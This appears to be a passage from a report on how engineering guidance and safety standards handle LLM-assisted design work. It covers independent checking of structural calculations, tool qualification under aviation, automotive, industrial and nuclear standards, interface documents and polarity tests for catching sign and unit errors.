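Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering associations, set up a working group on AI in 2025. The group's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (Cortis, Edman and colleagues) states that engineers are personally responsible for approving work and cannot delegate that responsibility to a tool. They should approve only work that they understand and can justify from engineering principles, evidence and standards. They should review AI output as they would any other outside input and, where necessary, verify it independently.

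How much checking the work needs depends on the harm an error could cause. Cortis and colleagues recommend a basic review for low-risk uses, such as improving the wording of a text. For medium-risk uses, such as preliminary analysis, they say a competent engineer should compare the output with known data, calculations or standards. High-risk uses are those that influence design decisions, safety-critical parts, regulatory compliance or formal sign-off. These need formal verification and validation, an independent review, and a clear trail back to the source data and assumptions.

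A number can move up a tier without anyone noticing. For example, an engineer might ask an LLM for a rough bending moment while comparing early layouts, which is preliminary analysis. If a colleague later copies the moment into the final design, it becomes part of a safety-critical calculation but has had only the lighter check. The colleague can also lose the sign or unit while copying it.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion by the Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), applies the principle of responsibility to a specific case. "Engineer A" used AI twice on a groundwater project after the mentor who usually reviewed the work had retired. Engineer A checked the key facts in an AI-drafted report against journal articles, but gave only a cursory review to plans and specifications produced with a drafting tool that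 was new to the market. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required.

The board accepted the technical review of the report but not the review of the plans. It held that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work, and that Engineer A had failed to keep "responsible charge" of the design. NSPE defines this as active involvement from conception to completion, so merely reviewing finished drawings doesn't qualify. The board compared AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints before the work starts, then challenge and understand the results before accepting them.

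An engineer who is involved early can help prevent convention errors by including units and positive directions in the constraints. Someone who sees only the finished plans has to work out what the numbers mean. Engineer A's client could spot the mistakes by reading the documents, but a drawing with reinforcement in the wrong face of a slab can look as complete as a correct one. The board doesn't say whether the case is real, so the case doesn't make up for the lack of documented AI incidents.

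The board also found no general duty to tell the client about AI use unless the contract requires it, although it favoured openness. A checker might therefore not know that an LLM was used in the design.

### What structural engineers should ask of an LLM

For calculations, IStructE advises engineers to treat an LLM as an inexperienced junior engineer who is overconfident and unlikely to ask for help.

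IStructE recognises the problem of unstated conventions. Colleagues in a design office share habits and experience, so they don't have to explain what a calculation should look like, but an LLM needs explicit instructions. The engineer should name the country, because it determines the design codes, and describe the type of structure, its materials and, if it is historic, its age. The LLM should then work through one step at a time, such as the bending resistance of a beam, giving the formulas and the clause and equation numbers, and defining all input and output parameters.

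A definition can meet this requirement without giving the sign convention, as in "M is the bending moment at the support, in kNm per metre". Adding "positive when the top of the slab is in tension" would also show where the steel belongs, but IStructE doesn't explicitly ask for this. GPT-5's errors on CircuChain suggest that even a stated convention needs checking.

IStructE also advises engineers to tell the LLM to explain the process without doing the calculation, and to have a human work through it. It says LLMs can't yet calculate reliably, and gives the June 2025 ChatGPT answer mentioned earlier as an example. This reason is weaker now that the best models solve nearly all the problems in some textbook-style tests. But a person who puts the numbers into the formula can still ask what a positive result means. They may not do so, though. The operator who typed in Hitomi's thruster settings,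 for example, didn't know that the signs mattered.

IStructE says engineers should check LLM-assisted work as they would a graduate's. For a calculation, they should know the process and check that the designer followed it correctly. They should also have the design code at hand, because LLMs often invent equations, and confirm structural analysis with simplified checks.

The comparison with a graduate has limits. A graduate who learns that the office treats compression as positive will probably remember it next month, while an LLM in a new session may need the same instruction again. A checker who knows the graduate may also know which mistakes to expect, but an LLM's mistakes can change when the supplier updates the model.

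IStructE strongly discourages firms from using LLMs to check designs without human review. It argues that LLMs lack the experience, judgment and understanding of context to recognise subtle but serious errors. Designers may use LLMs to look for omissions or inconsistencies in their own reasoning. But once a designer issues the work for review, a competent chartered or licensed engineer must check it and accept responsibility for its correctness.

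IStructE's argument is less convincing than it was in 2025, because recent models have succeeded at finding sign errors planted in clean textbook solutions. But those tests didn't include unusual project conventions or compare the models with practising engineers. The restriction is also a fairly small burden on firms, because the designer can still use an LLM before the human check.

### The four checking categories

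British rules on independent checks of highway structures go back to accidents in the early 1970s. According to the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges, structures in Australia, Wales, Germany and Austria failed during erection. After an inquiry, the Ministry of Transport decided to examine design criteria and methods but not computations. It required a certificate showing that someone had independently checked the design and its computations.

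CG 300, the part of the manual that governs approval, sorts structures into four categories. The following table uses the 2025 version, which National Highways has since replaced:

| Category | Examples | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single spans under 5 m; retaining walls over 1.5 m and under 2.5 m high | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 1 | Single spans from 5 m to under 20 m that cross at less than 25° from square; retaining walls from 2.5 m to under 7 m | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
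| 2 | Structures that don't fit the other categories | A separate team, possibly in the same organisation |
| 3 | Complex structures, including any with a span over 50 m; movable bridges; retaining walls of 14 m or more | A team from a separate organisation, which the approval authority must accept |

Structures in categories 0 and 1 must also follow the highway standards without departures. The approval authority can move a structure to another category because of its complexity, its lifetime cost or the consequences of a failure.

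The checker must do an independent analysis without exchanging calculation sheets with the designer. The two may consult each other to ensure their results are comparable, and they may use different methods. The authority doesn't review calculations, even if the designer submits them. The designer and checker therefore remain responsible for the arithmetic and for translating it correctly into drawings.

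For categories 1 to 3, the designer normally first has to obtain an Approval in Principle, the document of agreed design criteria. On the standard form, the designer has to give the methods of analysis, the assumptions about stiffness, and a diagram of the simplified structure that the engineers will analyse. According to a note on the form, "software" isn't a method of analysis, so naming an LLM presumably wouldn't be acceptable either.

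For categories 2 and 3, IStructE also requires the designer to record which LLM they used in the documents they hand over for checking. The checker shouldn't use the same LLM or any tool based on the same underlying model. IStructE warns that many companies' own tools are "wrappers" around commercial models, so two products with different names may miss the same errors.

This rule goes further than the 2025 version of the highway standard. The standard's checking clauses make the checker responsible for choosing suitable software but don't require a different program from the designer's. The independent "analytical models" in those clauses are models of the structure, not language models, so two teams could use the same LLM to build them and still comply.

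The different-model rule should reduce shared errors, but nobody has measured by how much. In the earlier illustration, 104 errors got through in 10,000 calculations when the blind spot covered 20% of errors. If using a different model reduced the blind spot to 10%, about 55 would get through. IStructE doesn't say whether a newer version of the designer's LLM counts as a different underlying model, so a cautious checker would use another developer's model or do the analysis without an LLM.

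Categories 0 and 1 also have a gap, because a human must do the check but IStructE doesn't tell that person to avoid the LLM the designer used. A checker who asked that LLM which face of a slab needs the steel might get the same wrong answer as the designer.

### One cantilever calculation through the rules

Suppose a designer uses an LLM to help design a footway slab that overhangs the edge of a bridge. The slab has the same dimensions and load as the earlier balcony, so it needs steel near the top to resist a moment of 20 kNm per metre of width. The LLM gives the correct formula but wrongly describes the result as a sagging moment, which would lead the designer to put the steel at the bottom.

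The slab's checking category depends on the whole bridge. If nothing else about the bridge is unusual, a single main span of 15 m puts it in category 1, 30 m in category 2 and 60 m in category 3. The table follows the calculation through IStructE's advice and the highway standard:

| Step | How someone could catch the reversed moment | How it could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the LLM | The designer defines M by the face in tension and compares the answer with that definition | The definition gives only a symbol and a unit |
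| Calculation by a human | The designer sketches how the slab bends | The designer puts numbers into the formula and keeps the word "sagging" |
| Approval in Principle | The diagram shows a slab supported along one edge, which gives the checker a source outside the calculation | The authority agrees the criteria but never sees the moment |
| Independent analysis | The checker starts from the diagram and finds tension at the top | The checker accepts the designer's description of the moment |
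| Comparison of results | The teams compare the tension face as well as the number | The teams compare only the magnitudes |
| Check of drawings and bar schedules | The checker compares the steel with their own analysis | The checker compares it with the designer's calculation, which has the same error |
| Certificate | A signatory asks which source the checker used | The signatories rely on the earlier steps |

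The two programs may use opposite sign conventions, which complicates comparing their results. If they do and both give +20, the moments act in opposite directions even though the numbers match. The engineers can detect this only by checking which face of the slab is in tension in each result.

The result of the drawing check depends on which calculations the checker uses. The Design Manual for Roads and Bridges requires the checker to confirm that the details accurately reflect the calculations, but the clause doesn't specify whose calculations. If the checker uses the designer's, the drawing will match them, because both put the steel at the bottom.

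The highway standard doesn't cover a balcony on an ordinary building. If the only check is an engineer reading the calculation as they would a graduate's, they will find a valid formula, correct arithmetic and the right unit. They would catch the error only through their general knowledge of cantilevers.

### What the rules tell reviewers to look for

Some guidance recommends little more than a review. *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024), which the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC) wrote for its member firms, offers "Human review and revisions" as a way to reduce or eliminate mistakes in generated content. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* suggests having a senior engineer review the design to protect against an AI's design error.

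Seniority doesn't make a reviewer independent, because a senior engineer who reads the LLM's working from the first page may adopt its mistaken convention. One person can't be both the engineer in responsible charge and the independent checker for the same calculation, because the engineer in charge has to direct the work from the start and the checker has to work without seeing the designer's calculations.

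The Institution of Structural Engineers also gives firms advice that would help after someone found an error. It says firms should have a way for staff to report concerns, anonymously if necessary, and a way to shut down an unsafe tool. It says they should also trace projects where the same error may have escaped notice. If a tool has reversed moments on one project, it may have done so on others.

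The more specific guidance differs in which conventions it mentions:

| Guidance | Units | Assumptions or design basis |
|---|---|---|
| IStructE on LLMs | Lists misapplied units as a weakness of LLMs | Country, design standards, and definitions of all inputs and outputs |
| Institution of Structural Engineers on implementing AI | Not mentioned | Retirement of tools based on an old edition of the design code |
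| Cortis and colleagues | Not mentioned | Traceable source data and assumptions for high-risk work |
| NSPE | Not mentioned | Guidelines and constraints that the engineer sets beforehand |
| Approval in Principle form in the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges | Tonnes and metres for exceptional vehicles | Loads, standards, stiffness, soil properties and a diagram of the structure |

None of these rules requires the engineer to state which direction is positive. A reviewer could count sign conventions among the "assumptions", but a hurried one may think only of loads and materials. The diagram on the approval form may be more useful than the general wording, because a picture of a slab supported along one edge shows how it will bend.

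Adding a line to the form for units, positive directions and reference levels would take little effort and give the checker something definite to compare with the calculation. No study has tested whether such a line reduces errors in practice.

### Is responsibility enough?

One view is that engineers don't need special rules for AI because their existing duties apply to any tool, including those invented after the rules were written. NSPE's board decided about 35 years ago that engineers could ethically seal documents made with computer-aided design if the work was under their direction and control. It now takes much the same approach to AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, a state regulator, also treats AI software as a tool that its rules don't directly ban. General duties also don't go out of date with each new model, and the threat of losing a licence gives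 engineers a good reason to check their work.

But responsibility only determines who answers for a silent error, such as a reversed moment, once someone has found it, and doesn't make the error easier to find. The crew of Air Canada flight 143 had a strong reason to get the fuel load right, since they were on board, but they still missed the wrong conversion factor.

Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), a guide for US architects, gives a hypothetical example of the same problem. An LLM combines a building code with an amendment from another jurisdiction and cites a fire-resistance provision that doesn't exist in the edition in force. Nobody is assigned to trace the citation, and the architect seals the documents without reading the provision. The architect is responsible throughout, but the error still goes unnoticed. The guide notes that a general instruction to review AI output leaves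 each person to decide what the review involves.

Independent checking is an answer to this objection because it produces a second result that can differ from the first. Engineers were presumably already responsible for their designs when the structures failed in the 1970s, yet the ministry added a compulsory independent check. Under the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges, this check doesn't reduce anyone's legal or professional responsibility. Engineers who are responsible for the result also have more reason to pay for a proper check and take its findings seriously.

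Independent checks cost money, so it makes sense to reserve checks by separate organisations for category 3, where a failure could do the most harm. But a reversed sign may be no less likely on a small bridge. A 4 m span normally needs no Approval in Principle, only a check by another engineer, who may be from the same team. For such work, writing "tension on top" beside the moment may be the cheapest protection.

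Legal 500 recommends recording the AI's contribution, the test, the source, the person who did the check and the result. For the footway slab, an entry might read: "Method from an LLM; tension face checked against the approved diagram by a second engineer; steel moved from bottom to top." A later reader would learn much more from this than from "AI output reviewed".

### Contracts, insurance and the 2026 legal statement

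Legal 500's *Addressing The AI Liability Gap In Construction Contracts* (2026) reports that no standard construction contract template contains rules on responsible AI use or on who pays if it causes a loss. It suggests clauses that would require human review, keep the normal standard of care, and make the AI user compensate the other party for losses caused by using AI.

A convention error could cause a dispute under such a clause. If an LLM gives a moment that is correct under one convention and an engineer reads it under another, the parties can disagree about whether the AI caused the loss. Writing the convention into the LLM's instructions would make the cause easier to establish.

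The article also suggests labelling documents that contain AI output with the tool's name and a statement that the user has reviewed the material for errors. The name would help a checker follow the different-model rule, but the statement doesn't show what the reviewer compared the work with. By contrast, signatories of Bristol City Council's *Design and Check Certificate* for highway structures certify that the design and check follow a particular Approval in Principle, so the certificate at least identifies the document the checker should have used.

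Many property and casualty insurers have introduced standard AI exclusions for policies renewed from 1 January 2026, according to a Legal 500 article. The article advises clients to ask for written confirmation of any AI exclusion and to require cover that doesn't exclude generative AI. Professional liability insurers are also asking design firms how they manage AI, which could encourage clearer checking procedures. But an exclusion could weaken checking if engineers avoid recording their use of AI for fear of losing cover.

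In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group that clarifies how the law applies to new technology, published the legal statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). It covers harm that nobody caused deliberately and concludes that existing law can largely handle such cases without a special liability regime, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports. The statement therefore clarifies the law more than it changes it. It isn't binding, although judges have adopted earlier statements by the taskforce.

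A contract will often settle who bears the risk. Negligence matters more for people without one, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. For example, a pedestrian injured when the footway slab failed would normally have no contract with its designer.

Legal Cheek, a legal news site, reports that under the statement professionals may be liable for failing to identify errors in AI output, for not investigating an untested tool properly, or for failing to use AI where a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism would have. Its examples concern lawyers, a radiologist and an auditor, so it is uncertain how courts would apply this to engineers. Given IStructE's advice, it would be hard to argue today that an engineer was negligent for not using an LLM as the independent checker. If running an LLM as an extra check before issuing work became normal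 practice, it would be easier to argue that a designer should have done so.

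## How safety standards treat software tools and test signs and units

Regulators have written much more about AI that runs on board an aircraft, such as a neural network that recognises runways in camera images, than about AI that engineers use during design. An LLM used to write an aircraft's control code mostly falls under older rules about software tools in general.

Under these rules, engineers first assess how a tool could harm the product. A code generator could introduce an error, and a test program could miss an existing one. Engineers then assess whether a later step would detect the error. They need little evidence about the tool itself if they fully check everything it produces, but they need to qualify the tool if they rely on its output without checking.

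### Aviation

DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft, and its companion DO-330 covers tools. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts them as one way to comply with US airworthiness rules. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informal paper by a user group, explains that a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. A compiler, which turns source code into machine code, typically doesn't need qualification because engineers test the finished software.

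DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria:

- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so they could introduce an error.
- Criterion 2 covers tools that could miss an error, if the developer also uses their results to justify dropping some other check or development step.
- Criterion 3 covers tools that could miss an error, if the developer relies on them only for what they check directly.

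For example, suppose a program compares the signs in some source code with those in the specification. It falls under criterion 3 if it replaces only a human review of those signs, but under criterion 2 if the developer also cancels some tests of the finished software because the program found no mismatches. *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) explains that DO-178C relies on several successive checks. A criterion 2 tool removes one of these checks, so the tool may need stronger evidence.

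How much evidence a tool needs also depends on the software's level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would be minor. Together they determine one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs):

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

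A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. At TQL-5, a developer using the tool can treat it as a black box and needs no evidence of how its maker built it.

*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) argues that code generation by models such as LLMs would need the strictest category because the code might contain bugs. Under DO-178C, that is true only for level A software whose code nobody verifies. The paper also says that compilers for safety-critical code should be qualified, which conflicts with the forum's account of aerospace practice. Aviation rules therefore let developers use an LLM like an unqualified compiler, if they verify all of its output.

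### Road vehicles

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, follows similar logic with different labels. Tool impact (TI) describes whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. Tool error detection (TD) describes how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch the malfunction. According to Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?*, the two combine into a tool confidence level (TCL) as follows:

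| Tool impact | Confidence that other steps prevent or detect the error | Result | Qualification needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible effect on safety | Any | TCL1 | No |
| TI2: possible effect on safety | TD1: high | TCL1 | No |
| TI2 | TD2: medium | TCL2 | Yes |
| TI2 | TD3: all other cases | TCL3 | Yes |

This scale also has a convention problem. Siemens describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence, while Bagnara, in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Devel.*, describes it as low. Bagnara means the confidence required in the tool, which is low when other steps would catch its errors. Siemens seems to mean the confidence that the process already provides. Both agree on the number, but someone who read only "high confidence" in a report could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether the tool needed qualification.

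To see how the scheme would treat an LLM, suppose that one writes the function that keeps a car in its lane. Let y be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, positive when the car is too far left, and let T be the steering torque in newton-metres, positive when it steers left. A simple rule is T = −4y. A car 0.2 m left of centre then gets −0.8 N·m, which steers it back to the right. If the LLM writes T = +4y, the car steers further left. The error could cause a crash, so the tool impact is TI2. The confidence level then depends on the tests:

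| Test | Correct function | Reversed function | Finds the reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on the lane centre, expects no torque | 0 | 0 | No |
| Car 0.2 m left, expects a torque of size 0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 | No |
| Car 0.2 m left, expects −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 | Yes |
| Car 0.2 m right, expects +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |

In a project with strong tests, an engineer who hasn't seen the LLM's code writes the signed tests from the specification. The engineer repeats these tests with only one lane marking visible, because the software may then calculate y in a different part of the code. The team also checks on a real car that the wheels turn towards the lane centre. If its other tests are equally thorough, the team can argue for TD1, which leads to TCL1, so the LLM needs no qualification.

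In a project with weak tests, the LLM writes the tests after it writes the code, and they are the first two in the table. A reviewer reads the code but takes the sign convention from the LLM's comment. The reversed function passes both the tests and the review. This is TD3, which gives TCL3, so the team would have to qualify the LLM or improve the tests.

The signed tests alone don't justify TD1, because the rating also covers other possible malfunctions. The LLM could have mixed up degrees and radians, left out the torque limit, or mishandled a lost camera signal.

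The two projects use the same LLM and get opposite results. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* notes that the classification depends on how a project uses the tool. A supplier therefore can't truthfully advertise an LLM as "TCL1" in general.

### Industrial control and nuclear plants

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard for electrical and electronic control systems, divides the software tools used in development into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, can't affect the final program or its data. T2 tools support testing or verification, so they can miss an error but can't create one in the program. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the program or its data.

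An LLM could belong to any of these classes. It would be T1 if it only edited the wording of a report, T2 if it wrote tests, and T3 if it wrote control code. An LLM that supplied a single number, such as the pressure at which a valve must open, would presumably also be T3 because the number ends up in the system's data.

For T3 tools, the standard requires evidence that the tool behaves as its documentation describes. Without this evidence, the developer must control the failures that the tool's faults could cause in the finished system. The Forum for Aeronautical Software warns that "qualification" has different meanings in IEC 61508 and in aviation. In aviation, qualification gives a tool credit on a particular system, while in IEC 61508 it describes a level of quality that the tool must have before anyone uses it.

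US nuclear rules (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix B) require companies to check that designs that matter to safety are adequate, whichever tools the designers used. Companies can do this through a design review, an alternative or simplified calculation, or suitable tests. The checkers must not have done the original design, but they may work for the same organisation. The rule refers to them as "individuals or groups", so using a second LLM without a human checker presumably wouldn't satisfy it.

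The American nuclear quality standard NQA-1 allows designers either to verify a calculation program in advance, within defined limits, or to verify its results each time they use it. Only the second option looks practical for an LLM.

### Why it is hard to qualify an LLM

An LLM can give different answers to the same question. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, says this fits poorly with qualification processes, where tools are expected to be predictable. It concludes that developers need a human in the loop until the standards change. The Forum for Aeronautical Software also says that a qualification plan may have to cover how a tool's determinism is ensured.

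Variation in an LLM's answers affects safety only if some of them are wrong. Two correct versions of the lane-keeping function could use different variable names and be equally safe. But nobody can show in advance that every version an LLM might write will have the right sign. A company could run a fixed copy of an open-weight model on its own computers and turn off random sampling, which should make the output much more repeatable, but the model might then repeat the same wrong sign every time.

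Each new version of a tool also needs requalification, which is slow and expensive, as *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* points out. The FAA circular calls for an analysis of the effects even when only the environment where a previously qualified tool runs has changed. A company that uses an LLM through a web service doesn't control that environment and may not know when it changes. This matters because an LLM's results can get worse without explanation, as Opus 5's did between Yang and Wang's runs.

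The third difficulty is that an LLM has no complete specification. Pothon explains that, from TQL-4 upwards, DO-330 requires the developer to describe all the tool's functions, including those the user doesn't need. The description must also cover how the tool can fail and how it responds to avoid producing wrong output. A conventional code generator can stop with an error message when it can't handle a diagram. An LLM that misreads a sign convention usually produces normal-looking code, and nobody can list all the inputs that would cause the misreading.

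TQL-5 looks more achievable because it doesn't require the developer to describe how the tool works internally. An LLM that only checks signs, without replacing any other step, would need only this level even for level A software. But the user would still have to state what the LLM must detect and show that it detects this in the environment where it will run. ELISA asks whether anyone can estimate how often an AI tool misses errors or raises false alarms.

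Testing can provide such an estimate, but it takes many tests. If a model makes no errors in n independent, representative tasks, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. A company would therefore need about 3,000 tasks with known answers, and no errors, to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 300,000 to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. It might have to repeat the tests for the next version of the model, and the results would be weak evidence about projects whose conventions were missing from the tests.

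An engineer can ask an LLM to write a small ordinary program, such as one that converts moments from one sign convention to another, and qualify that program instead of the LLM. The program always gives the same output for the same input, and a page or two can specify its behaviour completely. The Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that when someone develops a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool, any tool used in that development also needs qualification if nobody verifies its output. The engineer would therefore have to verify the LLM's code. Once qualified, the program could convert thousands of values without anyone checking each one.

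### Does checking cancel the saving?

When engineers use an LLM directly, the usual alternative to qualifying it is to verify every output, which may take as much effort as doing the work themselves. The committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage the use of tools partly because, according to Pothon, they can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. Qualifying a tool is worthwhile when it lets engineers stop checking the tool's output, but they still have to check the output of an unqualified LLM.

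Whether it still saves time depends on how much checking the work would have needed anyway. Suppose a function takes an engineer 10 hours to write by hand, and 2 hours to obtain from an LLM and revise. If it then needs E more hours of checking than the handwritten version, the saving is

10 − 2 − E = 8 − E hours

Developers of level A aircraft software have to verify human-written code thoroughly too, so E may be small. In a small design office where engineers mostly check their own work, an independent check of an LLM's calculation could take most of the 8 hours, or longer. Someone who is given an equation also has to work out where its signs come from, which an engineer learns by deriving it.

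Some errors are quick to find. The signed tests of the lane-keeping function would take a few minutes to write, while finding out whether a large structural model describes the right building can take days. The objection is therefore stronger where a checker would have to redo the analysis than where a simple test would reveal the error. None of the studies of LLMs described so far measured E on a real engineering project.

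When checking takes up most of the time saved, people have a reason to check less. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), warns that just placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough. The warning mainly concerns people who work with AI in operation, but an engineer who approves a long program after a quick read is in much the same position.

### What regulators say about AI as a design tool

EASA made the clearest recent statement on AI tools in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA says the rules for approved organisations that use AI-based tools should include a risk-based test of whether the tools need qualification. Tools may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies their output. Where safety depends on output that nobody has verified this way, EASA wants the tool qualified, with stricter requirements for higher risks.

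This extends the logic of DO-178C to AI and to aviation work other than airborne software. It would allow an LLM to write a control function if independent engineers verified it. However, the paper is a contribution to discussion, not a rule, and it doesn't explain how to qualify an LLM.

EASA describes its formal proposal of November 2025, NPA 2025-07, as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it covers AI-based systems that use supervised or unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI for later. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists AI-based tools separately from this rulemaking. The proposal therefore doesn't seem to cover how an engineer should handle code from an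 LLM. EASA also published a new draft of its AI guidance in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August.

In the United States, the FAA circular dates from 2017, before today's LLMs, and doesn't mention AI. But it covers software tools in general, so an engineer can still apply its rules on tools to an LLM.

The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE are preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. As of June 2026, they planned to publish it at the end of the year, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026). EUROCAE's *WG-114* describes the working group's main purpose as supporting the development and certification of aeronautical systems that implement AI, which suggests the standard will mainly concern AI in the product.

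ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety and AI systems, is more directly relevant to design tools. ELISA reports that the specification has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The specification was still a draft in June 2026, so a project can't yet treat the appendix as final.

Nuclear regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications in September 2024. The principles are broad considerations for developers and operators and do not include a scheme for qualifying design tools. In the United States, the design-verification duty in Appendix B still applies to LLM-assisted designs.

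### Interface control documents

All these rules depend on a later step recognising a wrong sign or unit, which requires a reliable record of the right one. Engineers often keep this record in an interface control document, in which the teams on both sides of a connection agree on what passes across it. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* provides an outline for a closely related document, the interface requirements document, with headings for the coordinate system on each side and for units and any conversion between them. European space projects have a separate standard for reference coordinate systems, ECSS-E-ST-10-09C.

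A coordinate system fixes the sign of a position or a rotation, but not of an electric current or a valve command. Those need an entry of their own. The following illustration shows what entries for the lane-keeping function and the car's brakes might contain:

| Quantity | Entry that leaves room for error | Complete entry |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral offset y | Offset in m | Position of the car's centre relative to the lane centre, in m; positive when the car is left of the lane centre |
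| Steering torque T | Torque in N·m | Torque applied to the steering column, in N·m; positive steers left |
| Turning rate r | Rate in rad/s | Rotation of the car in rad/s; positive is anticlockwise seen from above |
| Brake pressure p | Pressure in bar | Gauge pressure in bar; zero when the brakes are released |

The first entry is the easiest to misread. A camera supplier might measure the lane centre's position relative to the car instead of the car's position relative to the lane centre. The two values have the same size and unit but opposite signs. When the car is 0.2 m too far left, the lane centre is 0.2 m to its right, so the camera would send −0.2 instead of +0.2. The car would then steer out of its lane even if the LLM's function were correct.

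A worked example in the document would help prevent this, such as "Car 0.2 m left of the lane centre, driving straight: y = +0.2 m, T = −0.8 N·m." The camera engineers could compare this line with their own software and notice that the software gives the opposite sign. The same line can go into the LLM's instructions and the tests.

Someone has to write the interface document before the code, or at least independently of it. If a team asks an LLM to write it from finished code, it will probably describe whatever convention the code uses, even a wrong one, and tests based on it will then pass despite the error. Even a correct document helps only if someone checks the product against it, as the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter showed.

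### Polarity tests

In a polarity test, engineers make that comparison on the finished product by applying a known input and observing the direction of the physical response. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center requires such tests in its design rules, GSFC-STD-1000, for all sensors and actuators used in guidance, navigation and control, once the spacecraft has been assembled. The European standard for testing spacecraft, ECSS-E-ST-10-03C, also includes polarity tests.

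Suppose a satellite measures its rotation with a gyroscope and turns itself with a spinning wheel, and anticlockwise is positive. Before the test, an engineer uses the interface document to write down that if the satellite turns anticlockwise, the control system should push it clockwise. The team then turns the satellite slightly anticlockwise on its stand and watches the wheel.

The wheel should speed up anticlockwise, because the satellite turns the opposite way to the wheel. An observer who forgot this would think the correct response was reversed. Written expectations therefore have to describe what the observer will see, not only the sign of the command.

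Engineers can't always move a large spacecraft, so they may send an artificial signal to the control system instead. This tests the software, the actuator and the wiring after the point where the signal enters, but not the gyroscope. The test still passes if the gyroscope is mounted upside down, so the team needs to test or inspect the mounting separately.

As in the earlier controller example, two reversals can cancel each other out. Suppose the satellite also has a star tracker and thrusters, and that both the gyroscope and the wheel have the wrong polarity. Each combination of sensor and actuator then behaves as follows:

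| Sensor in use | Wheel | Thrusters |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope | Works | Pushes the wrong way |
| Star tracker | Pushes the wrong way | Works |

A team that tested only the gyroscope with the wheel would find nothing wrong, and the satellite might then fly normally until it switched to its thrusters. Testing all four combinations would reveal the problem. With three axes and two directions per axis, this requires 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 checks. Testing each sensor and actuator separately against the interface document would also find both faults.

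A test that checks only direction won't catch a unit error like the one on Mars Climate Orbiter. A thruster firing of 10 newton-seconds is about 2.25 pound-force seconds, and both numbers are positive, so the test also has to specify the expected number.

Engineers have to repeat the test after any change that could affect polarity, including new cables, code or settings. Goddard's rules also call for flight software that lets engineers correct a polarity error efficiently. This safeguard is useful, but it gives operators another setting whose sign they can get wrong. Settings sent after launch need the same test on a simulator, as the Hitomi failure showed.

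A polarity test can provide much of the detection that ISO 26262 gives credit for, because it can catch a reversed sign whether a person or an LLM introduced it. But it works only for products that respond visibly to a small, safe input. A balcony slab doesn't, so someone has to check the position of its reinforcing steel against an independent calculation before the concrete goes in.
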